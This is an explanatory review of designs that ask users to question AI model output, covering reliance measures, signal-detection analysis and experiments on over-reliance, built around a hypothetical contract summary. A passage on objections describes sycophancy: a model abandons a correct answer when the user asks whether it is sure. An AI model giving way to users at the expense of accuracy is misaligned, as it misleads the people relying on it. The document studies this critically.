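# Asking users to question and correct an AI assistant: designs and evidence

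## What it means to ask users to critique an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text and summarises documents in response to requests in ordinary language. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one. Developers have tried both to improve the models and to get users to help catch errors. Many assistants display a short notice advising users to check the answer. Some tools withhold an answer until the user has written their own, while others show an objection beside it or offer a button for reporting mistakes. Some courses teach people to spot errors before they use an assistant. An *invitation to critique* is any design feature of this kind that asks a user to look for, question or report errors in an assistant's output.

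In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small workshop buys a machine and asks an assistant to summarize the supplier's thirty-page contract. The summary lists the deadline for reporting defects as 21 days after delivery, but the deadline in the contract is 14 days. Every other line is right, including one that puts the notice period for ending the maintenance agreement at 60 days. If she relies on the summary and reports a fault on day 18, she will be too late.

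### The basic terms

*Over-reliance* means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong or worse than the user's own judgment. The owner over-relies when she copies "21 days" into her calendar. *Under-reliance* means rejecting an output when accepting it would have improved the result. She under-relies if she dismisses the 60 days as well, because an earlier summary cost her money, and works from her own guess of 30. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the helpful outputs and rejecting the harmful ones, so she would keep the 60 days and reject the 21. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about fifty papers for Microsoft, say that both over-reliance and under-reliance can leave a person and an AI system doing worse together than one of them would alone.

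These words describe what people do, which may not match how they feel. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust for this reason, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The workshop owner may think poorly of the assistant and still copy the 21 because the delivery van is at the gate.

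*Automation bias* lies behind many such acts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe it as a tendency to favour automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when more accurate, contradictory information is available. That fits the owner well enough, since the contract is in her drawer. The idea predates chatbots and comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review adds that fluent, assured language might plausibly make the bias more likely with generative models, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

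Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation without verifying it, as with the 21 days. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, as would happen if the summary had left out a clause on late-payment penalties and the owner had never looked for one. Invitations to critique mostly direct attention to what is on the screen, so a person who questions every line can catch a wrong deadline and still not discover a missing clause.

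In practice, outputs don't always sort neatly into right and wrong, or accepted and rejected. Passi and colleagues observe that most studies assume somebody knows the correct answer and that an output is either fully right or fully wrong. The owner's summary is partly right and partly wrong, so the owner has to check it line by line. The owner can at least check the deadline against the contract, but there is no comparable way to establish whether an assistant gave good career advice.

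A decision to follow an AI's advice can be judged by its outcome or by whether following the advice is a good policy. The same review cites an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the advice on the rare occasion when it is wrong counts as inappropriate if judged by outcome, even though it was clearly the sensible policy. The person in this example can only trust the AI or themselves, but the workshop owner can also check the relevant clause of the contract, which takes a minute. An invitation to critique aims to get people to make such checks where they are worth the time.

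### Why this counts as oversight

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what a system produces and step in when it goes wrong. People don't step in to fix an error they have already accepted, which is why Passi and colleagues list ineffective oversight among the consequences of over-reliance.

Under the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the provider must enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. An assistant that summarises supply contracts for a workshop would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find it surprising that the Act names this bias and no other. They also doubt that the duty goes far enough. It requires only awareness,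 and people can presumably be aware of a bias and still be affected by it. It also falls on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie with the organisation that uses the system.

Oversight also includes feedback. Developers use people's judgments of outputs to improve their models, so if the owner gives her summary a thumbs-up, the developer receives a wrong deadline marked as a good answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, work on scalable oversight, the search for methods by which a weaker judge can check a more capable system. In their account, AI would be most useful where expert human judgment is unreliable or hard to get, but establishing that AI is reliable there takes human judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better models make this problem worse, because their errors sit among more convincing outputs and are harder to detect.

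### One wrong deadline under five designs

The same summary, with the same mistake, could instead carry a *standing reminder*, a fixed notice under every answer that the assistant can err and that the user should check. The owner would have to decide to act on it, choose which lines to check and find the clauses herself. The notice would be identical if the summary had the deadline right. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, accordingly classes disclaimers as a way to give users a realistic picture of what a system can do. It treats signalling when to verify and making verification easy as two separate goals.

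Many people already have the realistic picture in outline. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Some respondents wanted to know exactly how to double-check. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about their own checking, 99 said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they know. The researchers point out that such users may skip checking when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot. The 21 days is an error of that kind, because three weeks is an ordinary period for reporting defects.

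Suppose instead that the tool withholds the summary until the owner types in how many days the buyer has to report a defect. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes users think about a task or an output before they can continue. If she opens the contract and finds 14, she will see at once that the summary's figure of 21 looks wrong. But she may just type a guess to get past the box, and if she guesses 20, the 21 will seem confirmed. The tool may also ask the wrong question, since one about payment terms would have sent her to a different page. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built a similar chatbot, in which users draft a tentative response before the model replies. They dropped several other ideas at the design stage because users would have spent their effort on managing the interface instead of the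 task, much as the owner does when she types a guess to get past the box.

A *provocation* is a short machine-written critique of an AI suggestion, or an alternative to it, that appears beside the suggestion. One beside the deadline might read, "Clause 8.2 may set a shorter period for visible defects." It might also be a question, such as "When would the buyer have less than 21 days?" Passi and colleagues distinguish the two forms. A critique describes why an output is wrong, whereas a question helps users reason about why it might be. Either form leaves the owner less to do than a bare reminder, because it points to a specific place. But it may cast doubt on the 60 days, which is correct, and a model that misread clause 8.2 once may misread it again and produce no provocation there. The same review also mentions a subtler risk, that people who see a model assess its own output may assume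 it can do so accurately.

Training takes place before the user has a real summary to check. A month before the machine arrives, the owner reads a set of practice summaries containing *seeded errors*, mistakes the trainers planted to see whether she catches them: a changed date, a dropped "not", two parties the wrong way round. After each summary she learns what she missed. When the real summary comes, nothing on the screen prompts her, so she has to remember the lesson, recognise that it applies and do the checking herself. Whether she catches a real error depends a good deal on whether the practice errors resembled it. The frequency of practice errors probably matters too, since a course in which every document contains three mistakes could give people the wrong idea of how often to expect one.

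The last design is a button marked "Report a mistake". It may remind the owner that mistakes occur, but it does not otherwise help her find one, and she can use it only after she has noticed that 14 and 21 differ. The button sends what she found to someone else, and she cannot control, or often even see, what happens to the report. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) includes a checklist for such forms, with questions such as whether users can cancel before they submit and whether the interface immediately shows that the feedback was submitted. With that confirmation, she knows that the report arrived, but not whether anybody corrected the summary or whether the next buyer will get the right deadline.

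### The argument in six premises

People who build these features rarely spell out why they should work. Put explicitly, the case needs something like the following.

1. Without a prompt, users question an assistant's output too little.
2. A request to question it changes what they do.
3. Their checks catch errors without throwing out correct answers.
4. They have something to check the output against.
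5. The habit lasts, and it transfers to other tasks.
6. An objection leads to a better answer.

Together, these premises imply that inviting critique improves the results people get with an assistant. They are logically independent, so an experiment that supports one may provide no evidence for the others. The designs also depend on them to different degrees. Training depends entirely on users forming a lasting habit, while a tool that asks its question every time hardly needs one, though its users may learn to click through. An owner who corrects her own calendar doesn't need the assistant to respond well to her objection, but the report button is useless unless someone responds well to the reports.

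Each assumption could fail while the others hold. The owner may already look up every date, in which case the invitation takes up her time and gains her nothing. Or she may be too trusting, as the argument supposes, but ignore the notice, as people ignore most notices.

The premise that she catches errors without discarding correct answers is separate from the one before it, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the request works on her, and she strikes out the 21 days but also the 60. She is doubting more, but she may not be judging any better. To judge better she would need *discrimination*, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to doubt. *Calibration* is related, and means the match between how confident a user is in an answer and how often such answers are right. Passi and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing functions can lead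 to under-reliance, because they lower people's opinion of the outputs and add mental work.

Users also need something to check the answer against. An owner who suspects that a deadline is wrong can't check it if she has only the summary and no access to the contract. Some checks also take more effort than others. The same review retells Fok and Weld's example of a maze. If an AI system answers only that a path exists, the user must solve the maze to verify the answer, but if the system draws the path, she can follow it with a finger. A summary that cites clause 8.2 is like the drawn path. But Microsoft cautions that some cited sources are fabrications and that the mere presence of citations can make people trust an output more.

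The habit of checking can also fade. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked results at first but grew more trusting with use. Even a firm habit may not carry over to other tasks, so someone who learned to check contracts may still take a machine's safety instructions on faith.

Finally, even if all of this goes well and she tells the assistant that the period is 14 days, it may repeat the 21. Or it may accept the correction out of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Passi and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly locates the Taj Mahal but, when the user asks whether it is sure, apologises and puts the building in Australia. A sycophantic model would correct the owner's deadline, but it would also change the 60 days to 30 if she objected to that line, and she could not tell from its reply which objection was sound.

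## The difference between doubting more and judging better

To tell whether a warning has made the workshop owner a better judge or only a more doubtful one, an observer has to know which answers were worth accepting and what she would have answered on her own. Counting how often she rejects an answer isn't enough, and neither is counting the wrong answers she still accepts, because that second number falls in both cases.

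### Answering twice

Researchers usually get at this with a two-stage test. The participant answers a question alone, sees the assistant's advice, and answers again. Where the advice matches her first answer she has nothing to decide, so the researchers set those cases aside. In the others she either switches or stays put, and the advice would either have improved her answer or not. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the test to compare a disclaimer with two other ways of presenting a language model's advice. They name the four outcomes:

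- Positive LLM reliance (PL): she switches, and her answer improves.
- Negative self-reliance (NS): she stays put, although switching would have improved her answer. This is under-reliance.
- Positive self-reliance (PS): she stays put, and switching would not have improved her answer.
- Negative LLM reliance (NL): she switches, and her answer gets worse or no better. This is over-reliance.

From the counts they compute three measures, *relative LLM reliance* (RLR), *relative self-reliance* (RSR) and the *appropriate reliance ratio* (ARR):

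RLR = PL / (PL + NS)

RSR = PS / (PS + NL)

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

RLR is the share of helpful advice that people follow, and RSR is the share of harmful advice that they resist. ARR compares RLR with 1 − RSR, the share of harmful advice that they follow. An ARR of 1 means people follow helpful and harmful advice equally often, and an ARR above 1 means they follow helpful advice more often.

Advice can count as "helpful" here even when it is wrong. If the owner's own guess is 30 days, the summary gives 21 and the contract has 14, the summary brings her closer to the right answer, so it helps on a scale where closeness counts, though closeness matters little for a legal deadline. "Harmful" advice includes advice that only replaces one wrong multiple-choice answer with another. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an older definition of relative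 self-reliance, by Schemmer and colleagues, that excludes this last case because it includes only people whose first answer was right. The two definitions coincide on yes-or-no questions, because when a person and an assistant disagree, one of them must be right.

The test has two weaknesses. Making people answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge, so a study that adds a reminder to the test measures the reminder's effect on top of a stronger intervention. The test also excludes cases where the person and the assistant make the same mistake. If the owner also guesses 21 days, she agrees with the summary and isn't counted, although checking the contract would have shown her the error. The test therefore measures how people settle disagreements with an assistant, but not whether they would look for an error they share with it.

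### A warning and a better design, in numbers

In an invented example, users disagree with an assistant 100 times. Following its advice would help in 50 cases and harm in the other 50. Users decide correctly when they follow helpful advice or reject harmful advice. In the last row of the table, every rate stays the same, but 90 of the 100 pieces of advice are helpful.

| | Baseline | General warning | Design that aids discrimination |
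|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice followed, of 50 | 45 | 35 | 44 |
| Harmful advice followed, of 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| RLR | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| RSR | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| ARR | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.76 |
| Right decisions, 50 helpful and 50 harmful | 55 | 55 | 69 |
| Right decisions, 90 helpful and 10 harmful | 83 | 67 | 84 |

The warning cuts over-reliance by a quarter, from 40 cases to 30, which would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But users also reject ten more pieces of helpful advice, so they make 55 right decisions with or without the warning. The other design reduces over-reliance to 25 cases and barely changes how often users follow helpful advice.

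When 90 of the 100 pieces of advice are helpful, the warning makes users much less accurate. Baseline users follow 81 of the 90 helpful pieces and resist 2 of the 10 harmful ones, so they make 83 right decisions. Warned users follow 63 and resist 4, so they make only 67, even though they over-rely on the assistant 6 times instead of 8. A warning can therefore reduce over-reliance but lower accuracy when the assistant is usually right.

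If q is the share of advice that is helpful, the share of right decisions is q·RLR + (1 − q)·RSR. A design that lowers RLR by one percentage point must raise RSR by q/(1 − q) points to keep that share the same. That is one point when half the advice is helpful, three points at 75% and nine at 90%. The invented warning raises RSR by one point for each point of RLR it loses, so it improves decisions overall only when most of the advice is harmful. The better design lowers RLR by 2 points and raises RSR by 30, so it improves decisions overall until about 94% of the advice is helpful.

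The quantity q is the share of disagreements in which the assistant's advice is helpful. It is usually lower than the assistant's overall accuracy, because the person already had many of the assistant's right answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in only about 62% of disagreements. A warning would therefore do less harm than the 77% figure suggests.

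An experiment on used cars found a similar trade-off in the opposite direction, with people accepting more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices in car listings were reasonable or too high. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or written explanations, or all of these. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. People followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). These changes, of 9.6 and 8.4 points, are roughly what would happen if people simply agreed with the AI more. Agreeing more improved their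 decisions because the AI was mostly right. No group reached the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its advice, and across the whole experiment, rejections of right advice outnumbered rejections of wrong advice by more than two to one.

It is probably common for a design to improve one rate and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features. But people shown examples were less likely to stand by their own judgment against wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the first difference could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%), but a study that measured only one rate would have missed one of these effects.

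### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates a user's skill at judging advice from her willingness to accept it. Each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to her, and she accepts it if it passes some threshold. On average, helpful advice seems a little more convincing to her than harmful advice. *Sensitivity* (d′, read "d-prime") is the distance between those two averages, so it measures how well she tells the two kinds apart. The *criterion* describes where she puts her threshold. A warning might change her criterion without changing her sensitivity.

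Berger and colleagues apply both ideas to advice from AI. Let H be the rate at which people follow right advice that contradicts them, and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice that contradicts them. In the terms used above, H corresponds to RLR and F to 1 − RSR. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination at all. A negative criterion means a leaning towards acceptance, and a positive one a leaning towards rejection.

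In the invented example, the warning makes users considerably stricter, moving the criterion from −1.06 to −0.39. It also lowers d′, which measures how well they tell helpful advice from harmful advice, from about 0.44 to about 0.27. With the warning, users followed 30 harmful pieces of advice and 35 helpful ones. If only their threshold had moved, they would have followed about 38 helpful ones. With the better design, d′ is about 1.17.

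Yet the warning raises ARR from 1.13 to 1.17. Whether the warning helped therefore depends on the measure used. For the same hundred decisions, ARR improves slightly, d′ indicates that users got worse at telling good advice from bad, and the number of right decisions does not change.

The disagreement arises because ARR is a ratio, which grows easily when its denominator is small. A very suspicious user might follow only 10 of the 50 helpful pieces of advice and 5 of the 50 harmful ones. Her ARR would be 2.0, higher than even the better design's, but her d′ of 0.44 and her 55 right decisions would exactly match the baseline. If 90 of the 100 pieces were helpful, following advice at the same rates would give her only 27 right decisions. ARR can therefore rise just because users become stricter, so readers need to see RLR and RSR separately. d′ also has limitations. It assumes two bell curves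 of equal width, and it has no finite value if users follow all of the helpful advice or none of the harmful advice, which happens easily in a small study.

People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed behaved a little like the suspicious user. When advice contradicted their first view, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates give an ARR of 1.7 and a d′ of only about 0.43. People settled about 17 or 18 of every 34 disagreements correctly, whereas always siding with the AI would have settled 21 correctly.

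Berger and colleagues compare this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. This gives an ARR of 1.34, a d′ of about 0.48 and roughly 21 correct settlements. The advice-takers had a higher ARR but got fewer cases right. Berger and colleagues attribute the advice-takers' poorer results to both weak discrimination and too little willingness to take advice. On the pooled rates, willingness seems to account for most of the gap, since the two values of d′ are so close.

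People who have just committed to an answer may reject an AI's advice because they want to defend that answer. Most people who use a chatbot ask it before settling on an answer, so these rejections are weak evidence that people are generally too suspicious of AI.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff, so the right level of strictness depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with a yes-or-no system does best with two thresholds, one for each of the system's answers. A general warning pushes every decision the same way, so it is poorly suited to setting two separate thresholds.

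When all mistakes are equally bad and 90% of the advice is helpful, even a good judge gains little from being strict. With a d′ of 1.17 and the best possible threshold, she would make just over 90 right decisions in 100, compared with 90 if she accepted everything.

### Confidence needs its own measure

None of these figures measures how sure people are. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measure this separately by asking participants how many questions they think they got right and comparing the estimate with the true number. The size of the gap is the degree of miscalibration, and its sign shows whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves.

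Suppose baseline users in the example believe they made 80 right decisions but actually made 55, so their miscalibration is 25. If the warning lowers their estimate to 55, they become perfectly calibrated on this measure but still make the same number of right decisions. They can know that about half of their decisions are wrong without knowing which ones. A finer method asks users to rate their confidence on each question. Bo and colleagues collect one rating before the advice and one after, then check whether confidence rises less when people have made the wrong choice about whether to rely on it.

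Confidence can also grow without closer checking. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), people planned events such as a camping trip or a team retreat. One of the two experiments randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none, and those who saw the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key planning step from each piece of advice. Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. A questionnaire about confidence alone would have made the advice seem purely beneficial.

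### When a check pays

So far every mistake has counted the same, which is rarely true outside an experiment. If the owner misses the deadline for reporting defects she may lose her claim on a faulty machine, while looking up the clause takes her a minute. On a simple expected-value argument, a check pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error (unrelated to d′), and L is the loss averted by catching it. The cost of checking is c, the chance that the check leads her to reject a correct answer is f, and the loss from doing so is G. The condition assumes that she can correct any error she catches.

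Suppose there is a 5% chance that the 21-day deadline is wrong, a 90% chance that she would find such an error by checking the contract, and a lost claim costs €4,000. Checking then saves her €180 on average. It takes a minute of her time, worth €2, and there is a 2% chance that she misreads the contract and discards a correct deadline. That mistake would cost €50, which adds about €1 on average. She should check the contract, because the average saving is much larger than the total cost of about €3.

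The notice period is a different case if the contract is at her accountant's and she has only a vague feeling that 60 days is wrong. By rereading the summary, she might catch one real error in ten but reject three correct figures in ten. Suppose a mistake either way commits her to another year of maintenance at €600. Her doubt would then save her €3 on average and cost her about €173.

Solving the condition for p gives the error rate above which a check pays:

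p > (c + f·G) / (d·L + f·G)

For the deadline, with the contract at hand, the summary would have to be wrong about one time in 1,200. For the notice period, without the contract, it would have to be wrong about three times in four. The difference comes partly from the stakes but mostly from having the contract to check against, which raises d and lowers f.

The same formula applies to the invented designs. The warning made users reject 20 more of every 100 harmful pieces of advice and 20 more of every 100 helpful ones, so d and f are both 0.2. If 10% of the advice is harmful and the extra effort is negligible, the warning is worthwhile only when following harmful advice does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting helpful advice. For the better design, d is 0.30 and f is 0.02, so under the same assumptions it is worthwhile when following harmful advice does more than 0.6 times as much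 harm as rejecting helpful advice. A warning that does little to help users tell harmful advice from helpful advice can still be sensible when errors are disastrous and rejecting advice does little harm, as with a drug dose that a pharmacist can confirm by telephone.

People already seem to make a rough version of this calculation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes research in which people over-rely less when a correct answer matters more to them. It contrasts making sure an email to a boss isn't unprofessional with judging the mood of a tweet.

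### When errors become rare and costly

As assistants improve, the probability of an error, p, falls. People may then give them more important work, so the loss from each error, L, may rise. If errors become ten times rarer and ten times more harmful, p·L stays the same, and it seems the value of checking should too.

It probably isn't, for two reasons. The owner pays to check every answer, right or wrong. At an error rate of 5% and a d of 0.9, she makes about 22 checks for each error she catches. At an error rate of 0.5%, she makes about 222, which at €2 a check comes to €444 per error caught. That is still worth paying if the error would have cost €40,000, but it won't feel worthwhile when she is checking her two-hundredth correct date.

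d is unlikely to stay at 0.9. Someone who has looked up two hundred correct dates will presumably check the next one less carefully, and Ibrahim and colleagues worried that the mistakes left in a better model may be those that look most plausible. If d falls to 0.3, a check is worth a third as much as before, even though the same amount of money is at stake.

When harmful advice is rarer, a smaller share of users' rejections is also justified. Users of the better design reject 12% of helpful advice and half of harmful advice. About a third of their rejections are justified when one piece of advice in ten is harmful, but only about 4% are when one in a hundred is, even though the users are no worse at judging.

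All this counts against doubting every part of an assistant's output equally. The owner would do better to spend her minute checking the defect deadline than the paragraph describing the machine. If a loss would close the workshop, she might reasonably check more than the averages would justify, because her other contracts couldn't make up for it.

Experiments have trouble reproducing conditions in which errors are rare. The car study gave each participant 16 listings, so if 1% of the advice had been wrong, about 85% of participants would have seen no errors. Researchers therefore make errors common. One in four pieces of advice was wrong in the car study, as was half of the multiple-choice advice in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. This gives participants more reason to be suspicious than most users of a good assistant have, so they may not follow advice at the same rate as people who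 rarely encounter errors.

### What studies count as success

In an April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They found no agreement on how to measure it. Ten studies took what the review calls the *traditional* view, which compares the person's final decision with the AI's advice. Ten took the *appropriateness* view, which also uses the person's first answer, as in the two-stage test. Two took a *dominance* view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

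The choice between the traditional view and the appropriateness view affects how cases are labelled. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives wrong advice and the final answer is wrong. In the review's comparison, the traditional view classes this as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view leaves it out because the person may have made the same mistake as the AI without relying on it.

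The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, was the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance, the older name for what Bo and colleagues call RLR, and nine reported relative self-reliance. According to the review's table, four studies measured over-reliance but neither under-reliance nor relative AI reliance. Most of those four also recorded some effect on accuracy, which partly guards against mistaking general doubt for better judgment. The table does not include d′.

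The same term can refer to different calculations. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the AI, divided by all disagreements. In the invented example, taken as yes-or-no questions, that is 40% at baseline. It falls to 8% when 90 of 100 pieces of advice are helpful, even though people behave the same way. RSR is 0.20 in both cases. The meaning of "appropriate reliance" varies too. Mishra and colleagues use it for the share of final decisions that are correct, so it rose in the car study although people had become no better at telling right advice from wrong.

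The studies' results are hard to combine because a positive result on one measure might have been a null result on another. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention had a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative influence and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

The reviewers also note that most of the measures come from classification tasks, where each item has one correct answer. Generative AI tasks often have no such answer, a difficulty Passi and colleagues also raised. Even when they do, an owner who accepted her whole contract summary would score positive reliance for the 60 days and negative reliance for the 21.

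## How often people question an assistant without being asked

Designers who invite users to critique an assistant assume that users question it too little unprompted. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, people often rejected advice, but they had already given their own answers. Several researchers have now studied people who could consult a chatbot first, as most users do.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

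In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. Participants typed their own answers, and most could first consult a chatbot on the page that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants didn't have to open the chatbot or follow its advice.

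The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The other 238 could consult one, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they had only some ability to tell the two apart.

That figure overstates how much the chatbot misled them, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with access to one got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The fall of about 14 points is an average over all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, including those where people never opened it. If the chatbot had no effect while closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people did open it. So out of every 100 times people opened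 a faulty chatbot, they followed its wrong advice about 80 times, and in roughly 27 of those they would otherwise have got the puzzle right. In the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway, though checking the advice more closely might have helped them get some of those right too.

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. Their data can't cleanly separate the two, because they count every case in which a participant followed wrong advice as surrender. That would include someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, and careful people also get these puzzles wrong. The experiment shows directly that people failed to detect errors. Lack of scrutiny is a likely cause,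 but not the only possible one.

The participants were confident, so they had little reason to look again. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

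### Time, money and feedback

In one of two follow-up experiments, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, with 450, some could earn $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's advice after opening it.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
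|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the three groups with no special conditions, people followed correct advice only 6 to 13 points more often than wrong advice. People with a 30-second time limit followed wrong advice slightly more often than correct advice, though the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance.

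With both pay and feedback, people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice slightly more often. A good invitation to critique should have the same effects. Their d′, calculated here on all the advice they asked for and not just on advice that contradicted them, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. This means a good part of people's usual failure to catch errors doesn't come from a fixed limit on their ability.

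The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. Feedback lets people discover that the chatbot is often wrong, and trainers can also use it deliberately. The other groups got none. The rewarded group also got better at the puzzles. On the one puzzle that everyone had to answer without the chatbot, they scored 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the others, and a person who can solve a puzzle can more easily spot a wrong solution to it. Even so, the rewarded group scored only 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice still lowered their score considerably, partly because they would have answered more puzzles correctly without it.

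Some people questioned the chatbot more than others. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to make a mistake by following it. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so. A designer trying to help those most at risk therefore has to reach people who see less reason to check and may find checking harder.

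### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't judge whether an answer is right can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people do this, using five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as which pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and could always decline to answer.

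In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult a model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded earlier. The rates were then 44% and 3%, the figures reported in press accounts such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Across all the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people in these groups rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

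These figures do not describe ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues wanted questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong almost every time. They chose details too minor to appear in much online text. They reasoned that when people follow good advice, nobody can tell whether they are delegating sensibly or accepting it without thought, but that people who follow advice that is nearly always wrong can't be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

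That argument works for the tool but less well for the people using it. They never saw the model's name and presumably judged it by other assistants they had used. The researchers also asked three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) the six questions. All three failed on the hardest but often got the others right. Someone used to models like those might reasonably expect an assistant to know that Asenath has a cat. Accepting the answer could be a reasonable policy that happened to turn out badly, as in Fok and Weld's example of the nearly perfect adviser. The researchers say that nobody has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually right.

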